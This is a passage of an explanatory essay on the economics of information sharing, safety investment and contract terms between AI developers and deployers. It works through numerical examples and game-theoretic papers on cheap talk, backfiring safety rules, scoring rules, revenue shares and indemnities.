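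The informed side in the experiment was the buyer, not the seller as with the developer, but both want the other side to invest more than it otherwise would. In AI, the buyer can also be the informed side. A deployer that tells its developer or cloud host how much usage to expect has a reason to exaggerate, so that enough computing capacity is available.

Companies may not behave like these participants, who were students making their own decisions for modest sums. A developer's statements may pass through lawyers and communications staff, and much more money is at stake. Personal honesty probably matters most in direct conversations, such as those between a developer's engineers and a customer's. The expectation of working together again can also strengthen trust. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* (Özer, Zheng and Ren, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment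 with participants in China and the United States, in which the prospect of a long-term relationship sustained both trust and honesty among the Chinese participants.

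## How shared information changes safety investment and who gains

In the reliability example, a deployer that learns the truth decides only whether to deploy. A real deployer can also change how much it spends on safeguards or buy a different model, and a developer that expects these reactions may change its own safety spending. After both companies react, one of them, or the public, can be worse off than if nobody had shared the finding.

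### What the deployer changes

Without safeguards, a finding lets the deployer use a reliable model it would otherwise have declined. Suppose the deployer can also pay 70 for staff to check every answer, which makes an unreliable model work as well as a reliable one and protects outsiders too. The deployer then gains 100 − 70 = 30 with either kind of model, so it goes ahead even without information. If it learns whether the model is reliable, it pays for the checks only when the model is unreliable, and its expected gain rises to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58.

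The finding is worth 28 to this deployer, all of it from avoiding unnecessary checks. The developer gains nothing from sharing, because it earns its fee of 30 either way. If staff checks were not an option, sharing would have raised the developer's expected income from 0 to 12.

Findings can also move sales between developers. In a version of the example without staff checks, a second developer offers a model that costs the same and has an independent 0.4 probability of being reliable. A deployer that learns whether each model is reliable finds at least one reliable model 64% of the time, so its expected gain rises from 40 to 64. If it chooses at random when both are reliable, each developer expects to earn 9.6, less than the 12 a single developer would earn.

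### How the developer responds

Suppose the developer can spend money to raise the probability that its model is reliable from 0.4 to 0.6. If the deployer sees neither the spending nor the result, the developer has no reason to spend anything, because the spending would not change its income. The deployer understands this, so it continues to assume 0.4 and declines to use the model.

If the deployer will learn the result, the improvement raises the developer's expected income from 12 to 18, so the developer will spend up to 6 on it. But the improvement adds 0.2 × 130 = 26 to welfare, so if it costs 15, the developer will not make it even though it is worthwhile overall.

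By contrast, a deployer that sees only the spending expects to gain 20 at 0.6 and always deploys, so the developer's income rises from 0 to 30. Some of the models will still be unreliable, and outsiders expect to lose 32.

| What the deployer learns | Most the developer would spend | Welfare added, before that spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the model is reliable | 6 | 26 |
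| Only that the developer spent the money | 30 | 18 |

A developer may spend more on safety work than it is worth if it can show only how much effort it made, but may spend too little if it shares the results.

### Safeguards that replace or reinforce each other

Two companies' safety efforts are substitutes if more effort by one makes the other's less useful. Suppose the clinic company's tool gives 100 dangerous answers, and the company can buy a filter that catches 90% of those that reach it. On its own, the filter would catch 90. If the developer's filter has already caught 90, the clinic company's filter catches only nine more.

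Two efforts are complements if each makes the other more useful. Suppose a nurse has time to check 100 of the 10,000 answers. She finds one dangerous answer on average if she picks them at random, but she finds 50 if the developer trains the model to flag 100 low-confidence answers and half of those are dangerous.

Learning that the developer's safeguards work well has opposite effects in these two cases. With substitutes, a clinic company that hears the developer's filter works well may cancel its own. Each company may also free-ride, benefiting from the other's effort without contributing. With complements, hearing that the developer's flags work well gives the clinic company more reason to hire the nurse. The main danger there is that neither company invests, because the developer may see no point in flags that nobody will check and the clinic company may see no point in a nurse who has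 to pick answers to review at random. They could solve this by telling each other their plans.

### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modelled how a developer and a deployer divide the work of improving a model. The game has three steps:

1. The companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer will get a share, d, and the deployer will get the rest.
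2. The developer brings the model to a performance level, x, and pays the cost.
3. The deployer raises the level from x to y, and pays for that improvement. The product then earns revenue equal to y.

In a simple version, each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds, so the developer's profit is dy − x² and the deployer's is (1 − d)y − (y − x)². The deployer, which acts last, improves the product until a little more work would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − d)/2. By the same reasoning, the developer adds d/2. With an equal split, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

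Both companies would do better if each added 0.5, since the product would reach 1 and each would earn 0.25. But each company pays the whole cost of its own work and receives only half the revenue from it. If the developer added 0.5, the deployer could earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, so it would have a reason to break any informal promise to match the developer.

A developer can profit from leaving the deployer a share of the revenue, because a deployer with no share would do no work. If improvements cost the developer twice as much as they cost the deployer, even a developer with all the bargaining power would take only two-thirds of the revenue.

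When there are many deployers, Laufer and colleagues sort them into contributors, who improve the model before selling it; free-riders, who sell it as it is; and abstainers, who do not use it. A deployer free-rides if its share of revenue from the unimproved model covers its fixed costs but the first small improvement would cost more than it earned. If neither the unimproved model nor a small improvement is profitable, the deployer abstains. If the unimproved model loses money but the first small improvement would earn more than it cost, the deployer contributes if some amount of work would make the product profitable, and otherwise abstains.

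Laufer and colleagues assume in their game that both companies know all the costs and that the deployer sees the developer's work before starting its own, so neither has private information. We can still infer from their formulas that, in the simple version, learning what the developer has done (x) would not change the deployer's effort, because the deployer adds (1 − d)/2 regardless. This follows from the assumption that the deployer's cost depends only on how much it adds. That assumption does not fit cases such as a deployer's safety filter that becomes less useful when the developer has a good one.

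### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

A later paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), applies the game to safety and adds a regulator. Before the companies agree on how to split revenue, the regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the deployer's finished product, or both. Safer products still earn more revenue, and if either company drops out, both get nothing.

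Suppose the companies split revenue equally and the rule requires only that the finished product reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 they would reach without it. The developer can now skip safety work entirely, because the deployer must then reach 0.49 alone or give up the product. The deployer's half of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.49², or 0.2401, so it goes ahead for a profit of 0.0049. The developer earns 0.245, compared with 0.1875 without the rule, and safety falls to 0.49.

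Safety can fall further than this. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by doing its usual work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of weak rules backfires for every fixed split that gives both companies a share. Their calculations show that this range is wider when the developer's share is larger.

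If the companies can renegotiate the revenue split after learning the rule, the developer does not have to stop work entirely. In the paper's example, with a minimum safety level of 0.49, they choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the deployer earns nothing. Each company adds 0.245 to safety, so the total still falls to 0.49. In another version, the companies can invest in both performance and safety. When the rule covers only the deployer, in the cases that Laufer and colleagues plot, the developer invests only in performance and leaves safety to the deployer.

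Safety rules for both companies can help everyone in the game. If the developer's model must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company earns 0.25, and safety is twice as high as it would be without regulation. Both companies prefer this outcome, but without rules they cannot trust each other to do the extra work. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

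The paper does not model private information, but its logic suggests that a deployer should be careful about what it promises. If the clinic company tells the developer that its insurer requires a separate safety filter, the developer can count on that filter just as it counted on the rule, and may spend less on its own filter. This inference applies only if the two filters are substitutes.

### Bargaining after the developer has invested

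*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing deployers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over a fee for access to its AI model, decides how much safety work to add, and chooses how much to produce. Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire.

Tsoy assumes that only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, such as fines or damage to their reputations. He reasons that the developer is hard to hold directly responsible because it does not fully control how deployers train and use the model. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to deployers. In the bargain, it recovers the cost of running the model and receives a share of the deployer's gain from using it.

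Safety work here means collecting examples and training the model on them. More examples make accidents rarer, but the developer's examples are less relevant to a given deployer than the deployer's own. Specifically, n of the developer's examples count as n^ρ of the deployer's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 3,600 of the developer's examples count as 60 of the deployer's.

The deployer has a target for the total, which depends on what accidents and data cost. Suppose it is 100.

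| Developer's examples | What they count as | Deployer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 3,600 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The two companies' efforts are therefore substitutes. When the developer does more, the deployer does less, but their combined effort never falls.

The developer may invest too little because it pays for all its safety work but receives only part of the gain. Suppose deployers pay by subscription, and half of their gain goes to the developer. If 3,600 examples would maximise the industry's combined profit, the developer collects only 900. The products are just as safe, but each deployer has to add 70 examples instead of 40. Ten deployers therefore add 300 extra examples to replace work the developer could have done once for all of them. The deployers would pay the developer to do more, but they bargain separately, after it has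 invested.

Competition pushes deployers to invest more in safety, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. As a result, deployers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also reduces their profits, which can lower total safety investment when a market becomes more competitive.

In this model, a minimum standard below the deployers' target changes nothing, and a higher one raises total safety investment unless it is so strict that companies stop using or supplying the AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. The formulas also suggest a more specific reason. Tsoy's deployers make up for any shortfall in the developer's safety work, with or without a rule.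 In the fine-tuning game, the deployer does so only when a rule forces it to, so introducing a rule lets the developer leave more of the work to the deployer.

Neither paper tests its model on data from real companies. Tsoy's model better describes a filter that any deployer would buy if the developer did not provide one. The fine-tuning game is closer to the case of a deployer whose own safety budget stays the same whichever AI model it uses. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become predictably rarer with more training data.

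In Tsoy's model, all the companies see how much the developer has invested in safety before they bargain. If deployers could not see this, a safer model would not bring a higher fee, and the developer would have no reason to invest. Deployers would then have to reach their target of 100 almost entirely alone. This is an inference from the model, but it matches the reliability example, where the developer improves its model only if the deployer will learn of the improvement. A developer that wants to be paid for safety work therefore needs to give deployers findings they can check.

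### When more information hurts

Someone deciding alone cannot expect to lose from free information, because they can ignore it. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general version of this result. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015) explain in *Value of information in noncooperative games* why it fails when several parties respond to one another. In their example, two manufacturers each choose how much to produce, and one that sees the other's choice first can earn a lower profit as a result.

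Suppose two companies have no costs, and the price is 12 minus the total amount they produce. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second company instead sees the first one's output before choosing, the first produces 6, knowing that the second will then do best by producing 3. The price falls to 3, so the first company earns 18 and the second only 9. The second company would like to ignore what it has seen and produce 4 anyway, but it would then earn just 8, so the first company knows it will not.

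A deployer can be in the same position. In the fine-tuning game with an equal split and a minimum of 0.49 for the finished product, the deployer earns 0.0049 because it sees that the developer has done nothing and so has to do all the work itself. If the deployer had to fix its contribution before seeing the developer's, it would add its usual 0.25. The developer would then have to do its part, or the product would break the rule and earn nothing. Safety would stay at 0.50 and the deployer would earn 0.1875. Laufer and colleagues do not consider this case, but it follows from their formulas. A real deployer could set a safety budget before seeing a new model, although it might then spend the money on the wrong safeguards.

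Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change would give a player more information but a lower expected payoff, unless the possible changes are limited. Sometimes all players would gain if they all knew less. These results don't show that such harm is common or that sharing a particular risk finding would cause it.

Information can also destroy insurance, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose 100 deployers use the same model, and ten of them will suffer a failure that costs 100. If nobody knows which ten, an insurer can cover everyone for 10 each (leaving aside the insurer's expenses). If the developer publishes a finding that identifies the ten before anyone has bought insurance, the insurer will charge those ten the full 100, and the others will not need cover. The total loss is still 1,000, but publication has replaced each company's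 certain cost of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, and most would have preferred the insurance.

Sharing the finding does only harm here because nobody can act on it. If each of the ten deployers could use it to prevent the failure at a cost of 40, the total cost would fall from 1,000 to 400. The deployers would do even better by buying insurance before the developer shares the finding, as long as the policy also covers prevention.

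### Findings that raise outside harm

An accurate finding can help both companies and still leave the public worse off, for example when it leads a deployer to drop a safeguard it no longer needs for its own purposes. In the example of the 100 dangerous answers, each one that reaches a patient now costs the clinic company 2 and patients 5. The developer's filter is equally likely to catch 90% or 50% of the dangerous answers, and the clinic company can pay 50 for its own filter, which catches 90% of what the developer's filter misses.

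If the clinic company doesn't know how good the developer's filter is, it expects a filter of its own to save it (18 + 90)/2 = 54, so it buys one. If it does know, it buys one only when the developer's filter catches 50%.

| Average result | Without the finding | With the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers reaching patients | 3 | 7.5 |
| Cost to the clinic company | 56 | 40 |
| Loss to patients | 15 | 37.5 |
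| Total | 71 | 77.5 |

The clinic company saves 16 and patients lose 22.5. If the company also had to pay for patients' losses, the second filter would be worth buying in both cases, so the finding would not change its decision.

Sharing a finding can also increase deployment. In the reliability example, suppose the developer shows the deployer how to catch the failures its customers would notice, but not those that harm outsiders. If this halves the deployer's loss from an unreliable model to 50, the deployer expects to gain 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 and always deploys. The developer earns 30, outsiders expect to lose 48, and welfare falls from 0 to −8. Persuasion could cause the same loss of welfare, but in this case it occurs without anyone exaggerating.

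A finding that makes a product safer can increase total harm if people use the product more as a result. If harm per use falls by 10% and use rises by 20%, total harm rises by 8%. Tsoy finds a similar effect when extending the model to include harm to consumers. Safety investment makes each use less risky but also lowers deployers' costs, so they produce more. The benefit of safer use is larger when training can remove most of the harm. When much of the harm would remain regardless of spending, the increase in use can matter more, and the best level of safety investment for society may be lower than in the model without consumer harm.

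## Payments for information and shared revenue

Sharing information can leave a developer or a deployer worse off, so one may have to pay the other before both want the information shared. Such a transfer payment changes what each company has reason to do or say. *Competition and Cooperation in a Two-Stage Supply Chain with Demand Forecasts* studies a supplier and a retailer that each have a demand forecast. It finds that sharing forecasts makes little sense unless a payment aligns the companies' interests, and that sharing without one may hurt either company or the whole supply chain.

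A deployer can pay for information, reward forecasts that turn out to be accurate, or give the developer a share of its product's results.

### A price for information

In the reliability example, learning whether the model is reliable raises the deployer's expected gain from 0 to 40, so the deployer would pay up to 40 to find out. But payment does not ensure a truthful answer if nobody can check it. A developer with an unreliable model would take the money, call the model reliable and also collect the fee of 30.

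The deployer could pay only for warnings. If it paid 20 for each one, the developer would earn more by endorsing every model. If it paid 40, the developer would earn more by warning about every model, including the reliable ones. At exactly 30, the developer would earn the same whether it lied or told the truth. A payment that depends only on what the developer says is therefore a poor way to get honest reports.

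Paying for information works better when someone can check it. Suppose it costs a developer 50 to prove that its model is reliable. The fee of 30 doesn't cover this, so the developer stays silent and the deployer declines. If the deployer pays another 25 for the proof, a developer with a reliable model provides it and makes a profit of 5. The deployer expects to gain 0.4 × 75 = 30, and expected welfare rises from 0 to 32.

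Sreenivas and Larson point out that in research on information markets, the seller mainly wants revenue. In their model, the informed side also cares what the other side does with the information, as a developer cares what a deployer does with it. An independent evaluator is closer to a seller who mainly wants revenue, so a deployer may get more honest answers by paying an evaluator than by relying on the developer, provided the evaluator has enough access to the model.

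### A reward for accurate forecasts

Payment can also depend on a forecast's accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability it really believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

Take the clinic company's question of whether the next model will be able to process referral letters by itself. The developer reports a probability, q. The outcome counts as 1 if the model can do the task and 0 if it cannot, and the company pays

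25 − 100 × (q − outcome)².

If the result is negative, the developer pays the company. The table shows what a developer that believes the probability is 80% would earn from different reports.

| Reported probability | Payment if the model can do it | Payment if it cannot | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 9 | −11 | 5 |
| 80% | 21 | −39 | 9 |
| 90% | 24 | −56 | 8 |
| 100% | 25 | −75 | 5 |

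The squared term gives the developer a financial reason to report its true confidence. If the company instead paid 1 for every percentage point the developer had assigned to the right answer, a developer that was 80% confident would expect to earn 68 by reporting 80% but 80 by reporting 100%.

In the referral example, a forecast that was right 80% of the time was worth 12 to the clinic company, so paying 9 for it on average would leave the company 3 better off. (A perfect forecast would earn 25, which is more than the 20 it is worth to this company, so the company would have to scale the payments down.)

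A developer's other interests can outweigh the score. Suppose a higher estimate makes the company more willing to wait for the new model, so the developer gains 0.4 in future business for each percentage point it adds to that estimate. It would overstate its forecasts by 20 points, because each point up to the 20th gains it more in business than it loses in score. A company that knew this could subtract 20 points to recover the real forecast, unless the reported forecast was 100%. This works because exaggerating further would cost the developer money, whereas with cheap talk the developer would respond to the subtraction by exaggerating more. Making the payments ten times as large would reduce the overstatement to 2 points, but the developer could then owe the company hundreds for one honest forecast that turned out wrong.

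The two companies also need to agree in advance on the test that decides the outcome. They should be careful about basing it on anything the developer controls, such as a release date. A developer that had staked money on an October launch would have had an extra reason to release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved over safety concerns.

### A share of the deployer's results

Suppose the developer in the reliability example receives its fee of 30 but also takes a share, c, of the deployer's gains and losses. If the deployer uses an unreliable model, the developer earns 30 − 100c. This is negative when c is above 0.3, so the developer would rather warn the deployer. If the model is reliable, the developer earns 30 + 100c and wants the deployer to go ahead. The deployer can therefore believe the developer without proof, reputation or commitment. The deployer's decision rule stays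 the same, because it keeps the same fraction of its gains as of its losses and still breaks even at a probability of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Developer | Deployer | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 30, share of 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee of 30, share of 35% | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Fee of 30, share of 90% | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| No fee, share of 23% | 12 | 40 | 52 |

With a share of 20%, the developer would still gain 10 from a successful lie, so the deployer ignores the developer's claim and declines. The threshold is the fee divided by the deployer's loss, so a lower fee requires a smaller share. With no fee, the deployer would gain 130 from a reliable model and lose 70 on an unreliable one, and any share would make the developer honest. A share of about 23% would then give each company what it would have earned if the deployer had known the truth.

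The developer's share has to include losses. A developer that shares the gains but not the losses still earns its fee of 30 from an unreliable model. Adding a share of revenue to the fee can make the problem worse. If an unreliable product brings in 60 before it fails, a developer that also receives 10% of revenue earns 36 by lying about the model's reliability. Replacing the fee with a revenue share is safer if failed products bring in little. Revenue is also easier to measure than losses, and a deployer that reports its own losses has a reason to overstate them.

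Companies can also share profits and losses by owning stock in each other. *Partial Vertical Ownership, Capacity Investment and Information Exchange in a Supply Chain* (Avinadav and Shamir) gives the example of Toyota, which owned 25% of the parts supplier Denso. In the paper's model, a retailer knows whether demand will be high or low, and its supplier has to build capacity before finding out. A retailer that expects low demand is tempted to claim it will be high. If the retailer owns part of the supplier, it bears part of the cost of the unused capacity. It tells the truth once its stake exceeds its gain from lying divided by the supplier's loss, which is the same calculation as 30/100 in the reliability example.

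The stake may need to be very large. In one of their examples, the retailer buys at 20 and sells at 30. Their figures imply that a lie would gain the retailer 30 and cost the supplier 50, so the retailer would need a 60% stake to be honest. (The model assumes that the stake gives the retailer no control over the supplier, which would be unusual at 60%.) If the retail price is 40, the retailer gains 60 and the supplier still loses 50. No stake is then large enough, because the lie increases the two companies' combined profit. The retailer needs a smaller stake when high and low demand are far apart, because it is unlikely to use much of the extra capacity but the supplier has to pay for all of it.

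A stake helps only if the company with the information owns part of the company that needs it. Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives Amazon a reason not to mislead Anthropic about demand for Claude, but it gives Anthropic no share in the results of Amazon or the companies that use Bedrock.

### How the informed side sets its share

A developer with a strong bargaining position could ask for much more than 30%. The deployer in the table still expects to gain 4 if the developer takes 90%, which is better than declining. Sreenivas and Larson studied this problem with a model in which the informed side charges for its advice. The sender makes the receiver a take-it-or-leave-it offer that sets how often the advice will be best for the receiver instead of the sender, and what share of the receiver's reward the sender will take. A receiver that refuses has to act without advice.

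The sender's best offer depends on a threshold for its share:

(what the sender loses by always giving honest advice) / (what the receiver gains from it).

Both amounts are measured by switching from advice that always suits the sender to honest advice. In the reliability example, the advice that suits the developer is always to deploy. Honest advice reduces the developer's expected income from 30 to 12, a loss of 18, and raises the deployer's from −20 to 40, a gain of 60. The threshold is 18/60 = 0.3, as before. Above it, the sender does best by always being honest. Below it, the sender is honest only as often as needed to keep the receiver following its advice, as in the persuasion example.

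In Sreenivas and Larson's simulation of a professor who recommends students to a recruiter, the professor gains exactly as much as the recruiter loses when the recruiter hires a weak student. No share below the threshold of 1 can therefore make the professor fully honest. Adding contracts changed little. The professor program's average reward per student rose from 0.54 to 0.55, and the recruiter's fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

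They also built a larger test on a grid of 100 squares containing an apple and a diamond, each of which reappears elsewhere when the receiver collects it. Only the receiver can move, and it is rewarded only for apples. The sender sees the whole grid and advises the receiver where to go. In different versions, the sender's rewards range from identical to the receiver's to directly opposed. The programs trained for 2,000 episodes and then played 100 test episodes, and the researchers averaged ten trials (20 for the receiver with a better search method). The table gives the results for a sender whose rewards are fairly close to the receiver's, at 0.87 for an apple and 0.50 for a diamond.

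| Receiver | Receiver alone | Free advice: receiver | Free advice: sender | Paid advice: receiver | Paid advice: sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees about 10% of the grid | −21 | 45 | 50 | 3 | 83 |
| Sees about 10%, with a better search method | −11 | 46 | 45 | 23 | 53 |
| Sees about 50% of the grid | 12 | 49 | 43 | 17 | 71 |

When the sender's and receiver's interests were reasonably close, the sender usually charged at least 80% of the reward if the receiver could see little of the grid, and about 60% if it could see half. Receivers that could do better on their own kept more of the reward. Similarly, a deployer that can run its own tests should be able to negotiate a lower price for a developer's findings.

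Payment sometimes improved the advice. When the sender valued diamonds more than apples (0.87 against 0.50) and the receiver could see little, the receiver collected 46 apples per episode with contracts and 31 without. But the receiver's reward fell from 11 to 4, because the sender took most of the gain.

Added together, the two programs' average rewards were lower with contracts in all 12 versions of the main grid experiment, though in some only slightly. In theory, a share only moves reward from one side to the other. Perhaps the receivers refused some offers, or the programs had not fully learned to use the contracts.

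These programs are simulated learners. The sender knows what is best for both sides, the receiver cannot make a counter-offer or go to another sender, and the contract is enforced automatically. A real deployer can often bargain and ask a rival developer for a quote. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a payment can make advice more honest without benefiting the receiver than they are evidence of how large a share any developer could take.

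### What the developer reveals before the contract

A developer can also influence the terms by hiding what it can do. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies a worker who chooses which abilities to reveal before a customer decides how to pay for results. The worker could be a developer that adapts a model for the clinic company. Suppose the adapted model will bring the company 100 and the work costs the developer 40. If the company knew this, it could pay 40 and keep 60. But if it cannot check costs, the developer can act as though the work costs just under 100. The company then pays that amount and keeps almost nothing, and the developer makes a profit of almost 60.

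Checking the developer's costs limits the trick but does not end it. The developer could still fail to mention that a few lines of instructions would do most of what an expensive fine-tuning job does, or spend money needlessly to make the work look more expensive. Deng and Li prove that the worker (here, the developer) can always secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest gain the two sides could make together, whereas the customer's share can be arbitrarily small. In an extreme case from earlier research, the work could be done at no cost, yet each side ends up with about 37% of the work's value and the remaining 26% is spent needlessly.

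The customer in this model never suspects that the worker is hiding anything. It judges what the worker can do from past jobs, in which the worker also behaved misleadingly. A deployer that asked several developers for quotes, or had engineers who understood the work, would be harder to mislead. The result therefore describes what concealment can achieve against a trusting customer.

### Buying in advance

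Supply-chain researchers have designed contracts that make forecasts credible by requiring the forecaster to buy something early. In *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2001) and *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006), a manufacturer has a private forecast and buys a component from a supplier. The manufacturer is tempted to exaggerate, as in the laboratory experiments on trust. Its counterpart in AI is a deployer telling a cloud host how much usage to expect, not a developer forecasting what its next model will do.

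Suppose a deployer will need either 100 or 200 units of computing capacity. It pays the host 10 for each unit it uses and makes a profit of 5 on each. A deployer with a good forecast has an 80% chance of needing 200 units, and one with a poor forecast has a 20% chance. Capacity costs the host 4 per unit to build, so the host wants to build the second 100 units only if the forecast is good. But the extra capacity is worth an expected 0.8 × 100 × 5 = 400 to the deployer with the good forecast and 100 to the other, so both would claim to have a good forecast.

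Now the host requires any deployer that wants the extra capacity to order 113 units in advance and pay for them whether or not it uses them. If demand is low, the deployer pays 130 for 13 units it does not need. The deployer with the poor forecast expects to lose 0.8 × 130 = 104, slightly more than the extra capacity is worth to it, so it does not order. The deployer with the good forecast expects to lose only 0.2 × 130 = 26, so it places the order. A flat fee would be a more expensive way for a deployer to show that its forecast is good, because the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the deployer with the poor forecast, and the deployer with the good forecast would have to pay it too.

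Özer and Wei also describe a capacity reservation contract, in which the manufacturer pays a fee to reserve capacity and its choice reveals its forecast to the supplier. They show that an advance purchase combined with a suitable payback agreement can make the two companies' total profit as high as if they acted as one. However, the supplier may not build the capacity it promised. Cachon and Lariviere find contracts that make forecasts credible both when the supplier must comply fully and when it keeps substantial freedom over how much to build.

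Avinadav and Shamir show that owning shares in the supplier makes a buyer less tempted to lie about its forecast, but also that an advance order costs the buyer less, because part of the money comes back through the shares. To prove a good forecast, the buyer may therefore have to place a larger or smaller advance order than it would without the shares.

A developer's equivalent of a firm order is a promise, such as an indemnity, that costs it money if its model falls short. That promise is cheaper for a developer that expects its model to work than for one that does not.

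### A payment that harms outsiders

All these payments are meant to align the developer's interests with the deployer's, which is good for the public only if the deployer has enough reason to avoid harm. In a variant of the reliability example, an unreliable model costs the deployer only 20 but costs outsiders 200. The fee is still 30, and the deployer still gains 100 from a reliable model.

Suppose the developer honestly reports that its model is unreliable. The deployer would lose 20 by using it, so it would decline. The developer then offers a rebate of 25. The deployer now gains 5 by using the model, and the developer keeps 5 of its fee. Neither company has deceived the other, and each is 5 better off than if the deployer had declined, but outsiders are 200 worse off.

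| Expected result | Developer | Deployer | Outsiders | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information, deployer always deploys | 30 | 28 | −120 | −62 |
| Deployer learns the truth, no rebate | 12 | 40 | 0 | 52 |
| Deployer learns the truth, rebate of 25 for an unreliable model | 15 | 43 | −120 | −62 |

With these figures, an uninformed deployer uses every model, so honest disclosure protects outsiders from an expected loss of 120. The rebate removes all of that protection, though both companies do better than with disclosure alone. Any rebate between 20 and 30 would have the same effect. In the original example, an unreliable model costs the deployer 100, so no rebate the developer could afford from its fee would persuade the deployer.

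Sharing the deployer's results would not help here. The threshold share is the fee divided by the deployer's loss, or 30/20 = 1.5, and a developer cannot bear more than all of the loss. As with the retailer that sells at 40, the two companies together profit from the bad decision, so aligning their interests more closely only makes them more likely to make it. A single company that trained the model and ran the product would also deploy the model.

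An outsider could easily mistake a rebate like this for an ordinary discount or a grant of free usage. They would find it hard to tell whether the developer was competing for a customer or paying the customer to accept a risk that would fall mostly on other people.

Payments can also prevent harm when the people affected are the ones who pay. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a case in which one party's actions affect another's reward, and the affected party pays to influence them. In the rebate example, outsiders would pay up to 200 to stop the deployment, and the two companies would agree to stop for slightly more than 10 between them. But patients who do not know that a clinic is using an unreliable model cannot make such an offer. The companies' joint gain is so small that a law making them pay for more than 5% of the outsiders' loss would also make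 the deal unprofitable.

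## Contract terms and liability for undisclosed risks

A developer can also agree to pay only if something goes wrong. In a warranty, it promises that a statement about its model is true and owes its customer money if the statement is false. In an indemnity, it agrees to cover certain losses if they occur. Either can make hiding a known risk expensive. Even without such a promise, the law can have the same effect by making a company that concealed a risk pay for the harm.

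### What an indemnity does to honesty

In the reliability example, suppose the developer agrees to pay the deployer 40 if the model turns out to be unreliable. A developer that hides an unreliable model earns the fee of 30 but pays 40, so it would rather warn the deployer than lose 10. A developer with a reliable model still earns 30. The deployer can therefore believe the developer without proof, and expected welfare is 52. The developer never has to pay the 40, because the deployer uses only reliable models.

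But the indemnity also makes the deployer more willing to go ahead. It would now lose only 60 if the model proved unreliable, so without any warning it expects to gain 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 by going ahead, whereas without the indemnity it would have declined. This is dangerous if the developer has not tested the model and so has no warning to give. The developer then expects 30 − 0.6 × 40 = 6 from the sale, outsiders expect to lose 48, and welfare is −38.

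The developer's incentive to test therefore depends on the size of the indemnity. The table assumes that the deployer can see whether the developer ran a test but cannot check the result.

| Indemnity | Developer's result from an unreliable model | Deployer's expected result from an untested model | What a test is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| 32 | −2 | −0.8 | 12 |
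| 40 | −10 | 4 | 6 |
| 60 | −30 | 16 | 12 |

With no indemnity, the deployer would not believe the result, so testing gains the developer nothing. With an indemnity of 32, the deployer declines untested models, so the developer has to test to earn its expected 12. At 40, the developer can expect 6 from an untested model, so a test adds only 6. At 60, it would lose money on average by selling an untested model, so a test is worth 12 again. Indemnities above 30 are large enough to make the developer honest. Within that range, a test is worth least (about 2) just above 33⅓, where the deployer starts to accept untested models.

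An indemnity can also make the deployer less careful after launch. Suppose the deployer could prevent a loss of 100 by spending 70 on extra checks. It would do so if it bore the whole loss, but not if it bore only 60. Developers can limit this effect by attaching conditions to the indemnity. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, customers lose their protection against copyright and similar claims over a model's output if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

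### What standard terms promise

The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such promise about reliability. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's Services Agreement, which took effect in May 2025.

| Subject | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes | 30 days after posting | 14 days after posting |
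| Update that makes the service materially worse | No specific right to notice | Email notice and a right to leave |
| Warranty about the service | None | The service materially matches its documentation |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Its data and prohibited uses | Its data, prohibited uses and its own applications |
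| Cap on most other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Security events the customer must report | Compromised accounts and attacks | Unauthorised access |

OpenAI replaced this agreement with a new version that took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses from it that keep the customer's right to leave and the exclusion of indirect losses. The customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to leave, and a clinic company would struggle to repeat its medical tests in that time.

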